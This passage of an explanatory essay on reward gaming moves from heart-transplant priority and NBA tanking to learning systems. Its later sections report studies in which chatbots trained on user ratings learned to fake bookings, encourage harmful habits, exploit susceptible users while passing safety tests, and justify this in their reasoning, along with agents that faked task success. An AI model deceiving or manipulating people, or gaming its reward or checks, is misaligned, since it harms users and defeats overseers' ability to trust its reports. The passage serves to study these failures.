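One useful measure is the patient's condition just before the pump went in. If blood pressure and blood flow were about as bad after 2018 as before, doctors were not putting pumps into healthier patients. OPTN has partial data of this kind, from 2,206 registrations for status 2 with a balloon pump in the first three years. Only 16.8 per cent followed an earlier status 3 form that recorded inotropes, and 34.7 per cent reported a sufficient dose of them in another set of data. Between 65 and 83 per cent therefore had no record of the treatment doctors would normally try first. But the status 2 form did not ask about these drugs, so some doctors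 may have tried them without reporting it, and in an emergency there may have been no time to try them.

Researchers could also look at patients whose treatment has no effect on any waiting list. Many people treated for cardiogenic shock will never be transplant candidates, for instance because of their age. If pumps had become more popular on their merits, pump use should have risen among these patients at the same time as among candidates. A sudden rise in October 2018 among transplant candidates only would suggest that the waiting list was the cause.

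Use of the balloon pump before transplant peaked at 952 recipients in 2021 and fell to 791 in 2024, while use of Impella, a small pump that sits inside the heart, grew to 1,103. Both devices can qualify a patient for status 2, so doctors had no obvious priority to gain by switching. This is mild evidence that medical judgement affects which device they use, even if the list affects whether they use one at all.

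The clearest test would be to remove the reward and see what doctors do, as happened with the HFC-23 plants when their credits ran out. OPTN has now done something close to this.

### Asking for a failed treatment first

The heart committee first considered moving patients with balloon pumps to status 3, but decided against it because the pump is the best treatment for some very sick people, who would then lose priority for having received it. The rule it chose instead requires a centre to show that the patient was in shock and that inotropes had failed.

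Carmack's briefing sets out the procedure. In the seven days before inserting the pump, the centre has to give either one inotrope at a high dose or at least two at lower doses. Within a single 24-hour period in that week, the patient must also meet all three of these conditions:

- a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) below 90;
- a cardiac index, which is the blood pumped per minute for each square metre of body surface, below 2.0 litres;
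- a pressure above 15 in the small vessels of the lungs, a sign that blood is backing up behind the heart.

If there was no time for these measurements, the centre can rely on evidence of an emergency, such as resuscitation or a blood pressure below 70. Status 2 then lasts 14 days. To extend it, the centre normally has to show that it tried and failed to take the patient off the pump while the inotropes continued.

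The committee applied the same rule to Impella and similar pumps so that centres could not avoid it by switching devices. It exempted surgically implanted pumps because it thought no one would perform such an invasive operation just to raise a patient's priority.

This is a better criterion than a pump alone, since a doctor can insert a pump at will but can't so easily give a stable patient the blood pressure of someone in shock. It still rewards some things doctors control. A centre now has a reason to start high-dose inotropes early, and these drugs can cause a dangerous fast heart rhythm. A patient in shock who develops that rhythm on the drugs can be given a pump and status 2 without further proof that the drugs failed. The committee added this route to spare people a drug that was harming them, but it means that a harm caused by treatment can now count towards priority. There is no evidence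 that any centre has exploited this.

OPTN's board approved the change in December 2023, but it took effect only in September 2025. The new forms first needed federal approval, according to the heart committee's minutes for that month (OPTN, 2025). The committee expected more requests for exceptions at first. Exceptions are a weak point because the review boards already approve a high proportion of requests. The boards process between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them for exceptions, and sometimes reject a request only after the patient has received a heart.

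*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 died less often than others in the same status, but far more often than patients in lower ones. This suggests that exceptions put most of these patients in roughly the right status and are not simply a loophole. The committee wants a single national board for adults, clearer rules about evidence and perhaps decisions on exceptions before the transplant instead of after it.

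### Scores that measure the patient

Even when tiers are well designed, a small change in treatment can move a patient from one to another. OPTN has planned since 2018 to replace the tiers with a points system called *continuous distribution*. Each patient would get points for medical urgency, biological factors, access to transplants and the practicalities of placing the organ, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024). A points system removes the boundaries between tiers, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that doctors could still influence the features that earn points. They recommend relying more on features that are hard to manipulate and randomly auditing the use of devices.

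Researchers have since published a score for the urgency part. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that it uses five laboratory values and four kinds of device. UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts* lists the laboratory values as albumin, bilirubin, sodium, an estimate of kidney function and a hormone the heart releases under strain.

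The researchers compared how well the score and the six statuses identify the patients in most danger. They used the *area under the curve*, which is roughly the chance that a patient who soon dies or becomes too ill for a transplant ranks above one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The statuses reached 0.693 and the score reached 0.807.

They also re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the current system, 11.2 per cent of the people at the head of the queue died within six weeks if they got no transplant. The score put different people first, and 15.7 per cent of them died. Ignoring distance would have raised the figure to 23.0 per cent. So the score finds sicker people. William Parker, who led the before-and-after study of 2018 and helped to develop the score, says it could save more lives. The re-ranking study doesn't establish how many, or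 examine how long these sicker patients would live after a transplant.

The score also doesn't fully prevent gaming with devices, because a doctor can still add points by inserting a pump. But a working pump improves the patient's blood flow and, with it, some laboratory values. If the score counted only those values, good treatment would lower a patient's priority, and centres would have a reason to delay the pump. Counting the pump can correct for this.

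The score's weights may also go out of date. The researchers fitted them to patients listed between January 2019 and August 2025, when a centre could get status 2 for a patient on a balloon pump without showing that drugs had failed. If the stricter rule works, patients on pumps will be sicker on average than those in the data, and the score will underestimate their risk.

OPTN paused work on continuous distribution in July 2025 to deal with a separate problem, organs that bypass the official order of the list. The committee's chair expected the pause to last up to about a year, but the six statuses were still in use in October 2026. OPTN had also approved a rule, due in September 2026, to raise the status of people who have spent years on a durable LVAD. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* argues that six to eight years is too long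 to wait. A wait of that length would, however, be hard to fake or hurry.

High priority now gives patients less of an advantage because more of them have it. In 2024, 54.9 per cent of adult recipients were in status 2 at transplant, and candidates in that status received hearts at a rate 14.3 per cent lower than in 2019. The share of candidates in status 1 rose from 7.8 to 9.3 per cent in a single year. Colvin and colleagues see the problems of the old three-tier system returning. If status 2 becomes the norm, a doctor who wants to get a patient ahead of the others has to aim for status 1, where the devices are riskier.

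### Losing games to win a player

North American sports leagues hold a yearly *draft*, in which clubs take turns choosing young players who are about to turn professional. The clubs with the worst records traditionally choose first, which is meant to keep the league balanced. One outstanding player can greatly improve a basketball team, so the first pick can be worth more than a few late-season wins. Deliberately losing to get a better pick is called *tanking*.

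Defeats are public and can't be faked, so a club that wants a worse record has to lose real games. It can do this without asking any player to miss a shot. In April 2023 the Dallas Mavericks owed their first-round pick to another club unless it fell among the first ten. They still had a slim chance of reaching the post-season, but they rested several important players and lost to Chicago. The National Basketball Association (NBA) fined them 750,000 dollars for conduct that showed a desire to lose, but did not accuse the players on the court of failing to try. Dallas kept the pick, which may well have been worth more than the fine. The league could show intent partly because of what the club had said in public, and a more discreet club might have blamed the same absences on injuries.

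The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that winning a game raises a club's chance of reaching the playoffs by p and lowers its chance of the first pick by q. If the playoffs are worth V and the pick is worth W, the club gains by losing whenever

qW > pV.

Suppose the draft pick is worth $50 million, reaching the playoffs is worth $20 million, and a win lowers the club's chance of getting the pick by 2 percentage points. The win then costs the club $1 million in expected draft value, so it is worth having only if it raises the chance of reaching the playoffs by more than 5 percentage points. Once the club is out of contention, a win can't improve its playoff chances, so the club gains more by losing whenever a win would lower its chance of getting the pick. No choice of draft odds can remove this incentive as long as a worse final record always improves a club's odds.

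Eliminated clubs also lose for innocent reasons, such as low morale or a wish to try out young players. Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to Win*, separated these reasons from deliberate losing by comparing three NBA seasons with different draft rules. In 1983–84 the worst clubs chose first, and a coin toss between the last-placed clubs of the two conferences decided the top pick. In 1984–85 all clubs that missed the playoffs had an equal chance at the top pick. By 1989–90 the league had a lottery that gave worse clubs better odds.

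After adjusting for team strength, Taylor and Trogdon found that eliminated clubs were more than twice as likely to lose as others in the first and third seasons, but not in the season with equal odds. Morale and the use of young players can't easily explain this, since both could have led to losses in all three seasons. The heart studies lack this kind of evidence, in which the reward is removed and then restored. Three seasons is a small sample, but Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010) studied a much longer run in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* and also found that clubs lost more late in the season when the draft gave them the most reason to.

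### Changing the odds

The NBA has moved back and forth between discouraging tanking and helping weak clubs. The equal lottery of 1985 removed an eliminated club's reason to lose, but Golden State, which had tied for the worst record, received only the seventh pick. From 1987 the lottery decided only the first three picks, so the worst club could fall no lower than fourth. From 1990 the worst of the eleven clubs in the lottery had 11 chances in 66 of the first pick, and the best of them had one. In 1993 Orlando won with that single chance, and the league then raised the worst club's odds to 25 per cent.

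After several clubs had spent whole seasons near the bottom, the NBA flattened the odds again. Since the 2019 draft, each of the three worst clubs has had a 14 per cent chance of the first pick, and the lottery has decided the first four picks. Falling from third-worst to worst no longer improves a club's chance of the first pick, but it still gives some protection, because the worst club can drop no lower than fifth and the third-worst can drop to seventh. Clubs slightly higher in the table still improve their odds by losing.

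The league used these odds through the 2026 draft and spent that season debating how to replace them. One idea was to give the worst clubs fewer chances in the lottery than those just above them. This would make last place unattractive, but a club could then choose which games to lose so that it finished where the odds were best. It would also give less help to clubs that are bad despite trying.

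### Rewarding wins after elimination

The *Gold Plan*, named after its inventor Adam Gold, reverses the incentive to lose by giving the first pick to the club that wins the most games after being eliminated from playoff contention. Weak clubs are usually eliminated early, so they have more games in which to collect wins. The Professional Women's Hockey League has used a version of this rule since its first season in 2023–24.

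Consider two invented clubs in a season of 82 games. Ash drops out of contention after 62 games, with 14 wins, and would win 5 of the remaining 20. Birch drops out after 66 games, with 17 wins, and would win 4 of the remaining 16. At the halfway point Ash had 9 wins and Birch had 11. The table shows who gets the first pick if both clubs try to win, and who gets it if Birch instead loses all its remaining games. We assume Birch does not play Ash in those games.

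| Who picks first | Both try to win | Birch loses its last 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest wins in the season | Ash (19 against 21) | Birch (17 against 19) |
| Most wins after elimination | Ash (5 against 4) | Ash (5 against 0) |
| Fewest wins at the halfway point | Ash (9 against 11) | Ash (9 against 11) |

Only the traditional rule rewards Birch for losing. The Gold Plan gives both clubs a reason to win until the last day. Under the halfway rule, the late games don't affect the draft.

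Under the Gold Plan, a club can still gain by losing earlier in the season. If Birch loses some games on purpose and is eliminated from the playoffs after 58 games instead of 66, it has 24 games left. At the same rate of one win in four, it collects 6 wins and overtakes Ash. It gives up its remaining hope of the playoffs, but that may not be worth much by then. The plan can also fail the clubs that most need help. If Ash were so weak that it won only 2 of its last 20 games, Birch would get the first pick by playing honestly.

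The halfway rule shifts the incentive to lose games to the first half of the season, when most clubs still hope to make the playoffs and so have more reason to win. But a club that knows in December that it has no chance would still gain by losing until the cut-off.

Banchio and Munro's *An Incentive-Compatible Draft Allocation Mechanism* addresses this by replacing the fixed date with a mechanism that follows the season game by game. A loss improves a club's draft odds only while the club still has more to gain from winning. In the terms used above, q has to shrink as p does, so that qW never exceeds pV. For a club that is nearly out of contention by December, the odds would have to stop changing early.

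This makes the league's help less accurate. If Ash's best player breaks a leg in February, after the club's odds have settled, Ash may finish far below every other club without improving its chance of the first pick. The league would also need to estimate how much each club values the playoffs and the pick. If it underestimates what a pick is worth to some club, that club will still prefer to lose. A club can also still trade its best players for other clubs' future picks, which may benefit it whatever its own place in the draft.

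## Learning systems that shape the states they are rewarded for

A basketball club that rests its best players in April does so deliberately. A learning program can arrive at the same kind of strategy without any plan, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high reward, whether the program handled a situation well or changed it into one that scores well.

### When training finds the strategy

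Suppose a program plans visits for the home-care company, which is paid when a client's need falls and charged nothing when it rises. One month the program happens to cancel a client's walks, and the next month the company collects the fee for her recovery, as in the reward loop described earlier. The program will learn to repeat this only if several conditions hold.

A learning system can game its objective in this way only if its actions influence the state it is rewarded for. A program that only orders rubber gloves cannot change anybody's need for care, however much reward it might get for doing so.

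The program must also count rewards that arrive later. With the earlier figures, cancelling the walks costs 180 euros now and brings in 240 euros one month later, net of the cost of physiotherapy. With a discount factor of γ, the program gains from cancelling only if 240γ is more than 180, which means γ must be above 0.75. For a *myopic* program, which counts only the current month (γ = 0), cancelling is a loss.

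A program can learn to shape the states it is rewarded for only if its feedback comes from states it has influenced. Suppose a company uses a program only to predict how much care each client will need, and trains it on a fixed file of last year's records. The program's predictions can't change the file, so it can improve its score only by predicting better. If the company retrains it every month on clients whose care depended on its predictions, it can also improve its score by making the clients more predictable.

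Finally, the program has to take the action at least once before training can reinforce it. Whether it learns the strategy depends partly on luck and on how thoroughly it explores, so a system that has behaved well for months may not have found the strategy yet.

### Short-sighted learners that invested in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early account of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their term *auto-induced distributional shift* means a change that a program causes in the data it receives. Such a change can be welcome. If a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. But the change is unwelcome when a news service scores its program on predicting clicks and the program changes readers until their clicks are easy to predict.

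In their terminology, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the program's score. It is *hidden* if the program would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited training, and otherwise it is *revealed*. Designers often unknowingly rely on incentives staying hidden. They may train a myopic program, see that it doesn't manipulate anyone, and then change the training method in a way that reveals the incentive.

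The researchers tested this with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0 so that the program should maximize only the current round's reward, and so defect. Cooperation is a failure in this test because the program is giving up reward now to be in a better state later.

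With ordinary training, the myopic programs defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each program still optimized only for the current round, but programs that habitually cooperated had better scores when the best were selected for copying. Selection therefore favored behavior with long-term benefits, even though the designers had left long-term rewards out of each program's objective.

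Even without this extra step, setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A myopic program was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the program tended to repeat itself, most of its experience of defecting came after an earlier defection, which pays −½, and most of its experience of cooperating came after cooperation, which pays 0. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

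As a remedy they proposed *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the game before it can benefit from having cooperated, so that another program benefits instead. In most cases this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, but with ten programs and very frequent selection it still reached 20 per cent.

It did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing readers an article raises their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. The researchers built in these effects, so the experiment could only test whether the training method strengthened them. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. Among programs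 with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused larger changes above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller ones below it, which suggests that a program has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence.

The news program gained partly by changing readers' interests, which induced a state it was rewarded for. It also gained from favourable selection when readers left because the service no longer suited them. This can happen without anyone's interests changing, just as a health plan can benefit from attracting people who avoid doctors.

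### Recommenders and users who are easy to please

Designers often choose long horizons deliberately. Recommendation services used to aim mainly at the next click, but many now use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects simulated users whose tastes depend on what they see. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because people with strong interests click more. A recommender with a long horizon therefore gains by moving users towards tastes that are easier to serve.

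In the simulation, the long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. So a short horizon can remove the incentive to change users without removing the influence on them, because whatever the recommender shows them still affects them.

Their proposed remedy needs a baseline, because people's tastes also change by themselves. The researchers used the preferences that a user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. They then measured how far a real recommender had moved the user by comparing two values for the items she chose:

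D = the sum over time of (value under her actual preferences − value under her natural preferences).

Suppose a woman would naturally have valued angry political videos of a certain kind at 2 each, but after months of watching them she values each one at 5. Each one she chooses then adds the difference, 3, to the distance. An ordinary engagement score would record only the 5, so a recommender could replace all of her preferences and still appear to serve her well.

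By this measure the long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. The second result is less impressive, because the penalized recommender was trained to do well on this measure. To apply the method to a new recommender before release, a company would train a model of its users on past data and simulate how their preferences would develop. In the experiment, such forecasts were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

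Choosing a baseline raises the same difficulty as it did with the vase and the winding road. Random videos also shape people, so "natural" is only a label for one particular influence. If a good recommendation gave a woman a lasting love of opera, that would count as a shift, and the penalty would discourage the recommendation. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They treat natural shifts as known to be fairly safe and don't claim that all other shifts are harmful.

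### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can influence people much more directly than a list of videos can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

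| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to indulge | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking, when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To report a booking that didn't exist, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user does it and enjoys it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users do it |
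| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in the same direction.

The booking and advice settings show the two forms of gaming. In the booking setting, the chatbot falsifies the record by confirming a flight that nobody has booked, and the user gives a good rating because she can't see that the tool has failed. In the advice setting, the chatbot induces the state that produces good ratings. The user actually takes up smoking and enjoys it for a while, so her good rating is honest. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since few people would start smoking and report back within the same conversation.

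The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. A long horizon is unnecessary when the reward is immediate and the harm is delayed. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. They expect better methods to fix the instability.

### When two users in a hundred are susceptible

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the experiment on personal problems with a mixed population of simulated users. Some had descriptions suggesting gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The others had descriptions suggesting independence and rated sensible advice more highly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users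 and to advise the others properly.

A simplified example shows why the small share of susceptible users offers so little protection. Of 100 users, 2 are susceptible, and all 100 give a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they prefer.

| Policy | Thumbs-up per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2 |
| Advise everyone properly | 98 |
| Encourage the 2, advise the other 98 | 100 |

If a chatbot trained on user feedback had to treat everyone alike, feedback from the majority would keep it honest. Once it can tell users apart, it can behave well towards 98 users out of 100 and still exploit the other 2. Training on feedback from paid raters reduces this risk, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

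This also makes the harm hard to find. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. These tests contain few cues that would identify a susceptible user, so the chatbot mostly behaves well on them.

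The models' written reasoning was little help either, because it rarely contained an admission of bad intent. The researchers had one trained model reason in writing before replying, which it had not done during training. The model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although it sometimes also expressed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. It is uncertain whether such text reflects how the model arrives at its replies.

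### Two fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. The harmful behaviour barely decreased, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But the models scored better on the standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Next, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including ones that used a detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the settings on personal problems and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline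 ones that had passed.

The filter stopped the booking chatbot from learning to report false bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to complain about not getting one. The home-care company in the invented example made the same kind of switch under its stricter audit, but this one occurred in an experiment.

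### From simulated users to real ones

None of the three experiments used real people. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing harmful chatbots to collect ratings would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. That is evidence from real people that models can learn through training to win undeserved approval, though the stakes were lower and the models produced false impressions rather than harmful states.

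*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of how far a chatbot can influence people, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read information cards. Afterwards, both groups stated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

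The researchers gave a current model a hidden goal, and in one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques. The model changed real people's beliefs and behaviour, with results that varied between subjects and countries. It was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often, so counting suspicious phrases is a poor way to estimate harm. Because the hidden goal came from an instruction, the results don't show that training on ratings would lead a model to manipulate people.

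The other conditions are also present in services that people use. Large companies, including YouTube and Meta, have worked on recommenders with long horizons, and some chatbot developers retrain their chatbots on users' reactions. This doesn't establish that these systems have learned to change people to raise their scores. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice had not yet been measured, and neither their simulation nor the two chatbot experiments measured it. A rise in engagement would not be enough evidence, because it could come from better recommendations or from changes in the users.

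A company could learn more by randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender for some months, then showing both groups the same selection of items. If the long-horizon group's choices were narrower and more predictable than the other group's, the long-horizon recommender would have changed its users and not just served them better.

### A game character that hallucinated success

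Researchers who build learning programs have many stories about rewards that went wrong, but often share them only in conversation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 of these stories in *AI Finds A Way*, including 16 new accounts from the scientists involved. The team had asked for surprising cases, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

Klissarov and colleagues gave a program the task of reaching a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game from 1987. The Oracle lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The program also received rewards for whatever a language model had judged to look like progress. It was credited with success in 40 per cent of its attempts, which was unprecedented, but recordings showed that it never left the first level. Instead, it hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations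 that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the program's character looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as a success.

The program falsified this record by making the character actually hallucinate within the game. The reward was for reaching the Oracle, which was several levels further down, so checking the dungeon level would have exposed every false success. In the home-care example, by contrast, the client truly couldn't cross the floor once the walking frame was hidden. Earlier programs had not found the trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's rewards led their program to explore more widely and encounter rarer parts of the game.

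Several other cases in the collection are also falsified records.

| Task | What the program did | What the researchers found or changed |
|---|---|---|
| A robot claw should grasp an object, and a person judges by video | Placed the claw between the camera and the object | Visual cues for depth solved the problem |
| A Minecraft player should craft tools | Used a glitch that shows an item in the inventory without making it | A version first trained on the opening minutes of human games did not do this |
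| A language model should write varied programming puzzles, and another labels the skills each one needs | Added comments claiming skills that the puzzle didn't need | The labelling model now sees only the code |

In the claw and puzzle cases, the researchers solved the problem by giving the judge a better view of what had happened. This would not have helped in a battle simulation built on the game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded programs for damaging enemy units, including their energy shields, some of which recover over time. The programs learned to hold off when they could have destroyed such a unit, wait for its shield to recover, and damage it again. The damage was real, so this is an induced state. It is also a reward loop like the bicycle's, and deducting points for recovered shields would have removed the benefit of waiting.

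A system can also induce the state it is rewarded for by manipulating the baseline used to measure it. In PAIRED, one program designs practice tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, and its reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The antagonist's score shows what is achievable, so the reward should favour tasks that are possible but that the protagonist hasn't yet mastered. Dennis and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot, letting the designing program change the forces on the robot's joints during each attempt. The program appeared to detect which of the two was controlling the robot, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making things easier for the antagonist. Both scores were accurate, but the difference between them no longer measured what the protagonist had left to learn. The researchers did not establish how the program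 told the two apart, though it may have relied on the different positions they tended to reach.

### Paying a program to create bugs

Designers sometimes want a program to create problems. Programs that repair software, for example, need many bugs to practise on, and collecting real ones with good descriptions takes a lot of human work. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a single language model play two roles. As the *injector*, it receives a copy of a real software project, breaks something, and weakens the project's tests so that they no longer detect the fault. As the *solver*, it receives the broken copy and the missing test requirements, and tries to repair the code.

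The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug completely:

- r = −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks;
- r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1;
- r = 1 − (1 + α)s if s lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers set α to 0.8. If the solver makes eight attempts at each bug, the rewards are as follows.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
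| Injector's reward | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |

The best result is a bug that the solver fixes exactly once, but aiming for that is risky, because one success fewer costs the injector 1.575 points. Suppose each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected reward is

1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)ⁿ].

This is highest when p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), whatever the value of α. With eight attempts, that is about 26 per cent. The formula therefore steers the injector towards bugs that the solver fixes about one time in four. As the solver improves, the same bugs earn less and the injector has to find harder ones.

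Most of the safeguards are meant to prevent false records. The training system runs the tests before and after the injector's change to confirm that tests which used to pass now fail. It also restores each changed file separately and rejects the bug if any of those files is unrelated to it. Before grading a repair, it puts the original test files back, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It deletes the project's version history as well, because the solver could look up the correct code there.

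These checks establish that a bug is real, but not that repairing it teaches the solver anything. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the injector could in theory use strategies to maximise its reward. The reward formula suggests one, because a bug that the solver fixes one time in four by luck earns as much as one that it fixes equally often by skill. In the training runs, an injector given plain instructions settled on superficial changes to single lines, from which the solver learned little. The researchers got better results by telling the injector to delete whole sections of code or undo earlier improvements.

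The home-care company's scheme was to break something and then earn a reward for repairing it, and here the same model is rewarded for both the damage and the repair. However, the damage stays in a disposable copy of the project, and the researchers judged success not by the number of repairs but by testing the model on two collections of real software problems that the injector had no part in making. The model's scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points, and it stayed ahead of a version trained on problem descriptions written or selected by people.

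## Making an agent indifferent to the state its reward depends on

When a program can influence the state it is rewarded for, the designer can try to change the reward so that the program's expected reward is the same whether or not it brings that state about. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call this *indifference*.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains the idea with a robot at a concert venue that may sell alcohol only to adults. At the door, the robot can give each guest a wristband saying "18 and over", refuse to give one, or ask to see the guest's ID. Later it works at the bar. Staff check the ID of one guest in a hundred at random and correct any wrong decision about a wristband.

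The robot loses a point for each mistake that staff find and for each guest it asks for ID. At the bar, it earns a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. Half the guests are adults, and the robot can correctly guess a guest's age group from their looks two-thirds of the time.

### What a wristband is worth

Of 600 guests, 300 look adult and 300 look under 18. On average, 200 of those who look adult are adults, as are 100 of those who look under 18. Staff check three guests from each group.

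| What the robot does at the door | Points at the door | Points at the bar | Total | Minors who get a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wristbands to guests who look adult | −2 | 300 | 298 | 99 |
| Gives wristbands to everyone | −3 | 597 | 594 | 297 |
| Asks everyone for ID | −600 | 300 | −300 | 0 |

The robot earns the most reward by giving everyone a wristband. Each reward would work well enough alone. If the robot were rewarded only at the door, it would decide who gets a wristband by how guests look, and if it were rewarded only at the bar, it would serve exactly the guests with wristbands. Adding the two rewards causes the problem, because a decision at the door then also determines what the robot can earn at the bar.

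A wristband on a 16-year-old is a false record of age. But the guest really has the wristband, so the robot has induced the state that the bar reward depends on. With these rewards, the robot gains by giving a wristband to a guest who looks under 18 unless staff randomly check at least three guests in four.

### Events the robot can and cannot rig

The bar reward is *event-conditional*, meaning that it follows one rule if some event X happens and another if it does not:

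R = I · R₁ + (1 − I) · R₀.

Here I is 1 if X happened and 0 if not, or a probability if the agent's observations do not determine whether X happened. R₁ and R₀ are the two rewards.

An event is *riggable* if its expected probability depends on the agent's policy, and *unriggable* otherwise. Having a wristband is riggable because the robot's policy determines whether half the guests or nearly all of them get one. Being over 18 is unriggable. In the home-care example, a client's need is riggable, but her date of birth is not.

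An agent cannot change the probability of an unriggable event, so it has no reason to try to manipulate one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore look for ways to replace a riggable event with an unriggable one that serves the same purpose.

### Rewarding what would have happened

A *policy counterfactual* makes the reward depend on whether X would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. For the robot, the default could be to ask every guest for ID. The designer first works out what the default would have led to in each possible starting situation. An adult would have received a wristband and a minor would not. The agent then uses its observations to estimate which starting situation it was in:

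P(Y | observations) = the sum over starting situations s of P(s | observations) × P(X | s, default policy).

Y is the event that the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs, which in this model means that the guest is an adult. The robot's actions can reveal more about the starting situation but cannot change it, so Y is unriggable.

With Y in place of the actual wristband, serving someone who looks adult earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and serving someone who looks under 18 loses 1/3 of a point. Giving out extra wristbands no longer raises the robot's score at the bar, so it gives them to guests who look adult, the policy that loses the fewest points at the door. The default policy would score terribly, but the robot only uses it in the calculation and never carries it out.

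With this method, staff can no longer use the wristband to control the robot. If they cut the wristband off a drunk adult to stop the robot serving him, the robot still earns a point by serving him, because he would have had a wristband under the default policy. The method also needs a model good enough to predict what would have happened under that policy.

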